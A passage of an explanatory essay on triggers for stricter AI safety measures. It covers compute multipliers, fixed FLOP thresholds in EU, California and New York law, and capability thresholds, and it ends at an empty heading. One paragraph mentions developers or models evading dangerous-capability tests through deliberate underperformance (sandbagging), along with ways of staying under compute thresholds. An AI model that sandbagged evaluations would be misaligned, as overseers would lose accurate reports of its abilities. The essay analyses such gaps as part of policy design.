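# Scale-up multipliers, compute thresholds and capability tests as triggers for stricter AI safety measures

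## What is a safety trigger, and what would make one good?

A safety trigger is a condition that, once met, obliges the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model to test the model more closely or add safeguards to it. A developer needs one when it is about to train or release a model stronger than its last, because it chose its present safeguards for a weaker model and nobody knows quite what the new one can do until testing is well advanced. The developer could decide case by case whether the old safeguards still suffice, but it would be deciding late, with the money already spent and a release date close. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body of leading developers, gives a related reason for setting thresholds beforehand: without them, decisions about safety measures may become ad hoc, and it is harder to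 hold anyone to account.

Companies and legislators have both adopted triggers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks may include if-then commitments. For example, a developer may commit to tighten security, restrict access and monitor use if a model proves able to help novices build weapons. The European Union, California and New York have written triggers into law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which academics wrote at the governor's request, reduces a threshold to a simple decision rule, in which a regulator compares some quantity with a set value and gives more scrutiny to whatever exceeds it. It is difficult to choose the quantity and to decide what should follow when a model exceeds the set value.

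### Compute, training and safeguards

Lawmakers have most often based triggers on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single calculations, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP here means a total, not the operations per second that chip makers quote. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, about 53,000 such chips would need a week to reach 10^25 FLOP.

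There is also a shortcut that needs no knowledge of the chips. For a standard dense language model, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses the usual approximation

C ≈ 6 × N × T,

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) and T is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model processes. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text comes to about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Since the developer picks both numbers in advance, it can work out the total before training starts. For a sense of scale, the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

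Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns general patterns from an enormous body of text and other data over weeks or months. Post-training then refines it, either by fine-tuning on chosen examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Post-training can add a lot of ability with little compute. Heim and Koessler reported that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, while post-training improvements could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They advised regulators to count only pretraining compute. That advice is now dated because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Reinforcement learning also takes more compute per token, because the model has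 to write the answers it learns from. This raises the multiplier in the formula from 6 to at least 8.

Safeguards are measures against misuse of a model, theft of it, or loss of control over it. Some change the model itself, as when a developer removes dangerous material from the training data or trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Others operate outside it. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists automatic classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways past the defences, and security controls. Security matters because a thief who copies the weights, the file of finished parameters, can run the model without the filters. To guard against loss of control, the policy includes monitoring and restricting what AI systems do inside the company. Filters take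 extra compute, and enforcement against suspicious users can obstruct legitimate safety research, so a developer has reason not to apply every safeguard to every model.

### Three kinds of trigger

A scale-up multiplier expresses a model's scale as a multiple of an earlier model's. In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (September 2023), Anthropic committed to testing for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. It also committed to pausing or delaying deployment if its safety procedures fell behind.

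A fixed compute threshold is an absolute amount of compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold (Rijo 2026, *Explaining frontier model*).

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability. A capability trigger requires stricter safeguards when tests show, or cannot rule out, that a model has reached that level. Anthropic's current policy sets one such threshold at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as science undergraduates, make or obtain chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage and then use them.

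Some of these measures track harm more closely than others. Heim and Koessler explain that training compute correlates with how well a model predicts text, which correlates with ability, which in turn correlates with risk. Each correlation is imperfect, so compute is a very crude proxy for risk. Ability is a closer proxy, but the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. Estimating risk directly would be better still. Aviation regulators cap the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but they have long records of how aircraft fail. The Frontier Model Forum considers such estimates too unreliable for AI at present, because AI has little history to draw on and may fail in new ways.

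### Screening and escalation

A trigger can screen models for closer testing or escalate the safeguards they require. Anthropic's fourfold rule was a screen, since crossing it led to tests and the results determined what came next. The bioweapons threshold triggers escalation. The EU threshold is harder to classify, because a developer whose model exceeds it must evaluate the model but must also mitigate systemic risks and secure the model against attack. Heim and Koessler interpret it mostly as a screen because, in their view, the codes of practice under the Act can tie particular measures to test results, and the Act lets a developer argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its training compute.

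Their general principle is that the cruder the proxy, the less burdensome and less final its consequences should be. Environmental regulation in the United States takes a similar approach. An ecological risk assessment begins by checking whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds some level, and a thorough study follows only if it does. Concentration alone is a poor measure of ecological damage, but this does little harm because exceeding the level only triggers a study.

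Much of the argument over compute thresholds conflates two uses: deciding which safeguards a model needs and choosing which models to test. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that training compute is a doubtful proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that the critique lacked nuance about the function that such thresholds can and should serve. Hooker's objection would be nearly decisive against a law that set safeguards by compute alone. It has less force against a law that uses compute to choose which models to test, but it still has some, because a dangerous model below the threshold may never be tested. The California group is unenthusiastic about compute and would not use it alone, but thinks it may work best as an initial filter that takes little effort to apply. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments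 might regulate the computation that models use after training, also keeps compute thresholds as a pre-screen but denies that they amount to a governance regime.

The confusion persists in politics. On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed safety cutoff at 10^25 FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he put the cutoff about 100 times below the leading models and warned of costs to smaller developers. Those costs would depend on what developers must do once they cross the cutoff. Notifying a regulator costs little, serious testing costs much more, and a small company might not be able to afford a full set of safeguards.

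Capability tests measure danger more directly than compute does, but they should not be used for screening as well. Thorough testing takes considerable effort, and most models are too weak to justify it. The results also come late, which is a problem for securing model weights because a thief could steal them during training, before the final tests. Heim and Koessler accept that compute may trigger a few precautions of this sort, provided the developer can drop them if tests later show the model did not need them.

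### Judging a trigger

The two errors that matter most are misses, where the trigger fails to catch a dangerous model, and false alarms, where it catches a harmless one. The table applies three possible compute thresholds to five invented models released in one year. We assume that we know which models are dangerous, though no regulator would. Model A is small, but its developer had unusually good biology data. Model D is large but only makes videos.

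| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Dangerous? | Line at 10^26 | Line at 10^25 | Line at 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 10^24 | Yes | Miss | Miss | Caught |
| B | 7 × 10^24 | No | Left alone | Left alone | False alarm |
| C | 2 × 10^25 | Yes | Miss | Caught | Caught |
| D | 6 × 10^25 | No | Left alone | False alarm | False alarm |
| E | 3 × 10^26 | Yes | Caught | Caught | Caught |

The highest line misses two dangerous models and raises no false alarms. Lowering it tenfold leaves one miss and adds one false alarm. Lowering it tenfold again leaves no misses but two false alarms. No line avoids both errors, because models trained with more compute are not always more dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum describes the same two errors in practice, saying that a compute threshold may miss small models with harmful abilities and overwhelm evaluators with large benign ones.

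The best threshold depends on whether crossing it triggers tests or safeguards. Suppose a round of tests costs $1 million and a full set of safeguards costs $20 million. If crossing the 10^24 FLOP threshold triggers only tests, the two false alarms, B and D, waste $2 million before the tests clear them. If it triggers the safeguards directly, they waste $40 million. A low threshold is therefore easier to defend for screening than for escalation, but screening relies on good tests. If the testers fail to bring out what C can do, C won't get the safeguards even though the screen caught it.

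A trigger can also identify the right models too late. It needs enough lead time, meaning enough warning for the developer to act before the danger arrives. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that developers can estimate compute before training, for budgeting, whereas test results require a finished model and the number of users becomes known only after release. Requirements for how training data is handled are hard to impose on a company that learns only after deployment that they applied to it. Safeguards also take time to build, especially those against weapons and serious cyberattacks.

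Outsiders should be able to check the measurement. The California group cites an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies judge for themselves whether it covered them, with the result that few acted as if it did. For ease of verification, Heim and Koessler favour compute, because firms that rent out chips can see how much a customer uses without learning its secrets. The California group observes that outsiders can repeat a risk test, while checking compute may require monitoring the hardware. Both points seem right, the first for a training run in progress and the second for a finished model that testers can access. In practice, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on compute figures from developers, with no independent technical means of verifying them.

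How well a trigger resists gaming depends on what a developer must give up to evade it. With a given algorithm, a developer that cuts compute to stay under a threshold gets a weaker model, which is roughly what the regulator wanted. A developer can get a low score on a dangerous-capability test while giving up much less, through a convenient choice of tests or through deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging. Compute thresholds can also be evaded. *Beyond Training* cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos that identifies four ways to reach leading capabilities while staying below a threshold, including using more compute when the model is run.

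Durability is the hardest quality to secure because the field moves so fast. The compute behind leading models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, so more and more models exceed any fixed compute threshold, while better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities below it. Heim and Koessler note that regulators might lower the threshold to keep track of capability, or raise it to spare the growing number of small developers who can afford to cross it. A capability threshold should last longer in principle, because the ability it describes, such as helping with a bioweapon, stays the same. The tests for that ability become outdated sooner, and Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. The California group proposes letting regulators replace the measure itself as well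 as revise the number.

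## How does a scale-up multiplier work?

A scale-up multiplier is a ratio, so the threshold it sets rises as models grow, and nobody has to revise the multiplier as computing gets cheaper. Anthropic (2023) adopted one because developers cannot test continuously. They train models in discrete sizes, and a serious test for dangerous abilities takes a long time, partly because the testers usually have to fine-tune the model first. Developers therefore have to choose an interval between tests, and if it is too long, a model can go from harmless to dangerous before the next test.

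### The 2x, 4x and 6x rules

Anthropic's fourfold rule applied even during a training run, and its first policy also promised tests every three months. OpenAI chose a smaller multiplier in December 2023. Its summary, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, promised evaluations "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs". A forum post, *OpenAI preparedness framework*, says the tests would happen at least that often, and that OpenAI would first fine-tune the model for dangerous abilities, then test it with and without safeguards. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, had the largest multiplier of the three. It aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

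Anthropic kept the fourfold step in versions 2.0 to 2.2 of its policy, which ran from October 2024 to February 2026, but added a quicker check before the comprehensive assessment. Under version 2.0, Anthropic first asked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to be comprehensively assessed. A model qualified if its gain on automated tests in risky subjects was worth 4x or more in effective compute, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of bringing out a model's abilities had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment at their discretion. Otherwise the model needed no further testing. When an assessment was required, Anthropic aimed to finish it and reach a decision within about a month.

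Reaching the multiplier led only to a test, and Anthropic's first policy set out what could follow from the result. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Level 2 was for the models of 2023, and level 3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of copying themselves without human help. If a model set off the warning tests for level 3 and the matching security was ready, Anthropic would activate that security and continue training. If the security was not ready, training would stop while staff checked whether the tests had been too cautious. If they had been, staff would write new tests, update the policy and resume training. If the model really was close to level 3, the pause would last until the security was in place. If the model had already passed the danger level, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once, and senior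 executives would consider deleting them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) also made safeguards depend on results. OpenAI scored each model as low, medium, high or critical on four kinds of risk. It set two limits on the score with safeguards in place, and doubling the compute changed neither. OpenAI would release a model only if the score was medium or below, and would continue developing it only if the score was high or below.

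Versions 2.0 and 2.2 of Anthropic's policy made one exception, in which a ratio applied directly to training. If a model turned out to need level 3 security that the company did not yet have, Anthropic would pause the pretraining of any other model that reached 1x the first model's effective compute, which meant any model at least as capable.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic gain:

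E = C × A,

where C is the FLOP actually used and A is the number of times less compute the new method needs than the old one for the same performance. Suppose a laboratory spends twice the FLOP on a new model and its methods have become 2.5 times as efficient. Effective compute has grown fivefold, which passes a 4x line. Raw compute has only doubled and does not reach it.

The laboratory can count C but has to infer A. It trains a series of small models with the old method, giving each more compute than the last, and measures each one's pretraining loss, which is how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The loss falls fairly smoothly as compute grows, and the laboratory extends this scaling curve to larger models. It then measures the new model's loss and uses the curve to estimate how much compute the old method would have needed to reach the same loss.

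In an invented example, loss falls along the curve in proportion to C^(−0.05), and the last tested model has a loss of 2.00. Doubling the compute with the old methods would lower the loss to 1.93. The new model uses double the compute and better methods, and its loss is 1.845. On the old curve, reaching that loss would take about five times the original compute, since (2.00/1.845)^20 ≈ 5. E has therefore grown about fivefold while C has doubled, so A is about 2.5.

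Because the curve is so flat, small errors in the loss become large errors in effective compute. In this example, misjudging the loss by 1% shifts the estimate by about a fifth. A true increase of 4x could be estimated as 3.3x or 4.9x, so a laboratory near the threshold could honestly conclude that it was above or below it.

The result also depends on which performance the laboratory measures. Anthropic's first policy gave loss on a test set as an example. Version 2.0 defined an increase of K as the improvement on relevant tasks that the baseline model would gain from K times its training compute. Anthropic planned to track this on a weighted mix of datasets related to its capability thresholds, such as coding and science. If a model with much better biology data improved by the equivalent of 6x in biology and 2x elsewhere, the weight on biology would decide whether it crossed the 4x line.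 Anthropic called the measurement an open research question and warned that it might replace the metric. The companies also did not share a common scale, so 4x at one laboratory might not have meant the same as 4x at another.

### Choosing the baseline

Suppose a developer releases a series of models, each with 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. If it compares each model with the previous release, the ratio is always 1.5 and a 4x rule never triggers a test, even though effective compute grows 58-fold after ten releases. If it compares each model with the last fully tested one, the ratio rises from 1.5 to 2.25, 3.4 and 5.1, so the fourth release triggers a test. Version 2.0 correctly used the last model that had a comprehensive assessment as the baseline. A quick preliminary check must not reset that baseline, because small increases could then add up again without triggering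 a full test.

Even with the right baseline, the test in this example comes at 5.1x instead of 4x, because the third release was below 4x and the fourth was above it. Larger jumps between releases can delay the test further. If a release just under 4x goes untested and the next is three times larger, the test comes at almost 12x. Anthropic's first policy avoided this by requiring a test during training, as soon as the model had grown fourfold.

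A model tested partway through training may perform worse than it soon will, because it has not been through all its fine-tuning. Anthropic's answer was to do some fine-tuning before testing, and to leave a safety buffer for whatever the tests still missed.

A multiplier also relies on a sound test of the baseline model. If the testers failed to bring out what that model could do, every later ratio is measured from a model that was more dangerous than they thought. Under Anthropic's first policy, if a released model turned out to be capable of passing the warning tests, the company would stop offering it to new customers and look for serious risks in its existing uses.

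### The safety buffer

The buffer is the gap between the level at which a test gives warning and the level that is dangerous. Anthropic aimed for a 6x buffer in its first policy, so a model that only just triggered the warning would need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous.

Suppose danger begins at D units of effective compute and warning signs begin at D/b, where b is the buffer. The developer tests after every m-fold increase in effective compute. In the worst case, one test falls just short of D/b and finds nothing, so the next comes at almost m × D/b. For that test to come before the danger does, m × D/b must be less than D, so the testing step m must be smaller than the buffer b.

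Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 100 units of compute and the buffer is sixfold, so warning signs first appear at about 16.7 units. A developer who tests after every fourfold increase might test at 16 units, find nothing, and test again at 64, where the signs appear in time. If the developer tests after every eightfold increase instead, the test after 16 comes at 128, when the model is already dangerous.

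The ratio b/m is the room left after the latest possible warning. The table shows this ratio for the three published steps, assuming a sixfold buffer for each, although only Anthropic set a buffer of that size. It also shows how often each rule would have required a test at the pace Anthropic estimated for leading models between 2018 and 2024, when training compute grew 4.2x a year and algorithms became 2.8x a year more efficient, or about 11.8x a year combined.

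| Testing step | Developer | Time between tests | Room after the latest warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | OpenAI (2023) | 3.4 months | 3x |
| 4x | Anthropic (2023) | 6.7 months | 1.5x |
| 6x | Google DeepMind (2024) | 8.7 months | None |

A sixfold step therefore needs a buffer of more than sixfold. Anthropic's 1.5x buffer was meant to let training continue during the tests, but it left little time. If a 90-day training run at a steady pace would reach the danger level on its last day, the buffer covers the last third of the run, or 30 days. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy allowed about a month for testing and a decision. That would leave no time to build new security, which is why the first policy also needed a commitment to pause.

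The arithmetic is sound, but it needs a value for b that nobody knows how to measure. To claim a sixfold buffer, a developer must predict how much more compute would take a model from a given test score to a dangerous ability. Anthropic found that it could not do this with confidence. In its review of the policy's first year, still published on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the company admits that the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer, and that staff relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal as long as abilities improved smoothly with scale. If a dangerous ability appeared suddenly, tests on weaker models would give no warning and the buffer would give no protection.

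Version 2.0 dropped the sixfold figure on the grounds that the science of evaluations was too immature to support a precise one. Instead, staff made informal forecasts of how much test results would improve before the next round. If a model scored just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could also limit further training to less than the usual 4x until the stronger safeguards were ready. This was sensible because it allowed tighter limits on the models closest to a threshold, but it left the exact limit to one person's judgement.

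### Why the rules also counted months

In version 2.0, effective compute describes a pretrained model. The developer then improves that model with fine-tuning, better prompts and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). Anthropic said in the policy that it had no metric for how much ability these improvements added, so it counted calendar time instead.

The first interval between tests was three months. Anthropic doubled it in version 2.0 because teams were spending their effort on frequent tests instead of thorough ones and better methods. Rushed tests are more likely to miss something. But a longer interval also gives a model more time to improve between tests. Anthropic informally estimated the gain from post-training at 3x a year, which is roughly 1.32x in three months and 1.73x in six.

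Anthropic counted pretraining and post-training progress separately, so a model could gain almost 4x from pretraining and almost a full interval's worth from post-training before either condition triggered a test. The combined gain could reach 4 × 1.32, or about 5.3x, under the first policy, which is within the sixfold buffer, but 4 × 1.73, or about 6.9x, under version 2.0. This broke no rule, because version 2.0 also dropped the sixfold figure, but the original margin was gone. The estimate also assumes that post-training improves at a steady rate. A new reinforcement learning method can deliver far more than six months' ordinary progress at once, and a trigger based on elapsed time would not detect the jump.

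### What replaced the multiplier

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and removed the fourfold step. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still listed first on Anthropic's policy page when the page was updated on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). Under this version, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports.

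Anthropic must publish a separate analysis between reports within 30 days of either of two events. The first is the public release of a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks Anthropic has already analysed in public. The second is a finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than all of those models, either because it might pursue goals of its own or because it might automate AI research. The policy does not define "significantly" numerically.

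The new rule keeps the sound baseline, because it compares a new model with those already analysed, not just the previous release. But it no longer sets a point during training when a test must happen. It depends on releases, internal use and publication dates, all of which come later. It may also adapt less well to a change of pace. Anthropic illustrates a doubling of the rate of progress with effective compute growth rising from 9x to 81x a year. A 4x rule would require a test every 7.6 months at the first rate and every 3.8 months at the second. Under the new rule, the schedule for Risk Reports would stay the same, and any extra analyses would depend on whether the company judged a model significantly more capable.

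The old number also involved much judgement, since Anthropic chose the datasets, set the weights and fitted the curve. The loss of the mid-training test probably matters more. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists, as one limitation of its analysis, that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. Testing at set intervals of scale cannot rule out such a change, but it limits how much a model can grow between tests.

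The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) now calls for tests during development and before deployment. It says that advances in reasoning can unlock new abilities with less training than before, so the company releases better models more often. OpenAI therefore wants automated tests that can keep up with the releases, and occasional deeper examinations to confirm that the automated tests work. Testing at set stages suits this kind of progress better than a doubling rule, because a little extra training might produce a large gain without ever adding up to a doubling. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework after its Astra model came close to the highest threshold for cyberattack ability.

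Google DeepMind dropped the sixfold figure when it revised its framework in February 2025. Each warning test now has an alert threshold, set to flag a model that might become dangerous before the next round of tests. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or lower the threshold. The framework still includes a buffer but no longer specifies its size, and outsiders cannot tell from it when the next test is due.

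Anthropic's rules may again address the speed of scaling, though in a different form. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development in its October roadmap. Anthropic reasoned there that policies against releasing dangerous models may need an added element to address the speed of development.

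## How does a fixed compute threshold work?

A developer can compare a planned model's compute with a fixed threshold without needing an earlier model as a baseline or a scaling curve. This suits lawmakers, who have to write one rule for companies with very different methods, including some that have never trained a large model. The drawback is that the threshold stays the same as models grow, so somebody must decide when to change it.

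### The laws and what they require

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, contained the first compute threshold in force anywhere, according to the law journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Companies had to notify the federal government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, report how they secured the weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. A lower threshold of 10^23 operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025, but state law still uses the 10^26 figure.

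| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | What a developer above it must do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US, 2023) | 10^26 | Notify the government, report on security, share red-teaming results | Revoked |
| AI Act (EU, 2024) | 10^25 | Notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, mitigate risks, secure it, report incidents | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
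| SB 53 (California, 2025) | 10^26 | Publish a short report at release and report incidents; publish a full safety framework if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | 10^26 | Much the same as in California, with incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The AI Act's test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models. Under the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, a model is still presumed to pass this test once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies the rule. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but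 the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

Under the guidelines, a developer should estimate the total compute before the main pretraining run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer has two weeks from then to notify the Commission, possibly months before there is a model to test. If it is below, the developer must keep tracking the total, because any further training it does counts towards the same model, even after release. A developer that fails to notify risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

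The developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model is not among the most advanced, for example with actual or forecast benchmark scores. It cannot rely on good safeguards, because the European Commission considers that a well-protected model still poses the risk that the protection is meant to reduce. The duties apply while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The developer may request a reassessment six months after the designation.

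So the Act can correct both false alarms and misses, one model at a time. The remedy for misses is probably weaker, because the developer of a model above the threshold must notify the Commission, whereas the Commission must find out for itself that a model below the threshold is dangerous.

California's SB 53 has two tiers of developers. The enacted text, reproduced by the policy archive AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has started training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or intends to use that many. Every frontier developer has light duties, which include publishing a report at release on such things as the model's languages and intended uses, and reporting a critical safety incident within 15 days. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a framework that describes its capability thresholds, the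 safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, and its use of outside assessors. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from its own internal use of its models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill set no specific standards for these disclosures. A company's compute and revenue therefore determine whether it must have a capability trigger, but the company decides what the trigger contains. This may change, as the state announced next steps on mandatory safety standards on 18 November 2026 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If California applies such standards using the same definition of a frontier model, an error in the threshold will harm developers or the public much more than it does now.

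The committee added the revenue test in July 2025, at $100 million, to avoid overburdening smaller startups. Lawmakers later raised it to $500 million to answer opponents of the bill, according to a September 2025 committee analysis. Although revenue is a reasonable guide to which companies can afford compliance, it poorly predicts how dangerous their models are. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and few sales could train a model as capable as any without having to publish a safety framework. The legislature appears to have accepted this knowingly, since its findings acknowledge that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that further legislation may then be needed.

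New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than California's law. The version that the governor signed in December 2025 also covered distilled models, which are small models trained on a larger one or its outputs, if the compute cost more than $5 million. It defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million in total on compute (JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*). The governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The Act now covers the same models as California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. California's law has no clause on distillation.

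Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's SB 53 as the inspiration for the New York and Illinois laws.

### Counting the operations

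The Commission's guidelines accept the approximation C ≈ 6 × N × T for large dense language models. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes about two, because the model multiplies by each parameter and adds the result. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Reinforcement learning also requires the model to generate the token first, which takes another two, so the multiplier is at least 8.

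Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model with 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is nearly four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the American one.

DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, needs more care. It has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides most of them into groups and uses only a few groups for any one token. About 37 billion parameters are active at a time, and the model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

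6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

This is a third of the EU threshold. Putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula would give 6.0 × 10^25, well above the threshold. The guidelines' wording could contribute to this mistake, because it defines N as the total number of parameters. But the guidelines give the formula only for dense models. Their more general method multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, so only the active parameters count.

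Compute is a better measure of training than parameter count alone. The European Commission lists a language model with 3.8 billion parameters that took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. It also lists one with only 600 million parameters that took more compute, 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer used about eleven times as many tokens.

A developer can also count from the hardware:

C = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation.

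One of the Commission's examples used 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which can perform 989 trillion operations a second. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, this comes to about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP. A firm that rents out chips knows the hours and the type of chip, but utilisation is harder to establish. Assuming 40% instead would lower the total by a fifth.

The guidelines allow for such uncertainty by accepting any estimate that, in the developer's best judgement, is accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25. This hardly matters for most models. An error of that size would not move Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek-V3 across the 10^25 threshold, for example. It does matter to a company that plans to train a model with just under 10^25 FLOP.

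### What counts towards the total

Deciding which computation to include is harder. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute and that most estimates cover only the final pretraining run. The two calculations above also cover only that run, but the EU and California both count additional computation.

| Computation | EU guidelines | California's SB 53 |
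|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts |
| The developer's own fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts under the general rule, without being named | Counts by name |
| Generating synthetic training data | Counts unless the data are public | No provision |
| Training the larger model behind a distilled one | Does not count | No provision |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | Do not count | No provision |

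The EU's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes the compute used to generate synthetic data (data produced by an AI model), even if the developer discards some of that data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. The guidelines also require developers to count anything that directly contributes to updating the parameters. Together, these rules strongly suggest that a developer should count every attempt a model makes at a problem during reinforcement learning. The guidelines do exempt the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers.

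The treatment of distillation is more questionable. Suppose a company trains a large model with 10^26 FLOP and uses it to write private training data for a small one. The small model's total includes the compute used to write the data and train on them, perhaps 5 × 10^24 FLOP, but none of the 10^26. The small model therefore stays below the EU threshold, although much of its ability comes from a model far above that threshold. New York's original clause on distillation addressed this case.

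Heim and Koessler advised counting only pretraining, which would have kept the total simpler. They argued that the research linking compute to performance measured pretraining, and that developers fine-tune the same model so often that regulators would have to keep remeasuring it. Now that reinforcement learning has grown, the broader count looks right, although it makes the total harder to compare with older estimates.

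The European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, and the original model is classed as having systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission chose a ratio because the same change, made with the same data, takes more compute on a larger model.

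A third of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Another company could therefore use 10^25 FLOP to modify the model, as much as the Act's threshold for an entire model, without normally taking on a provider's duties. Post-training can add a lot of ability with very little compute, so a third seems much too high as a test of whether the risk has changed. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet it and calls the rule primarily forward-looking. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning for the same purpose.

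SB 53 is unclear about firms that fine-tune another company's model. A model's total compute includes the original training run and any fine-tuning a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". If a small firm adds 10^24 operations to another company's model of 2 × 10^26, the resulting model is above the 10^26 threshold. Yet a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the definition, and the small firm has used only a hundredth of that amount. The natural reading is that the firm is exempt. New York's Act is clearer about companies that do not train models. It excludes those that only use, license, host or build applications on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A company that fine-tunes someone else's model does more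 than that, so the exclusion does not settle whether the Act covers it.

### The case for compute as a first filter

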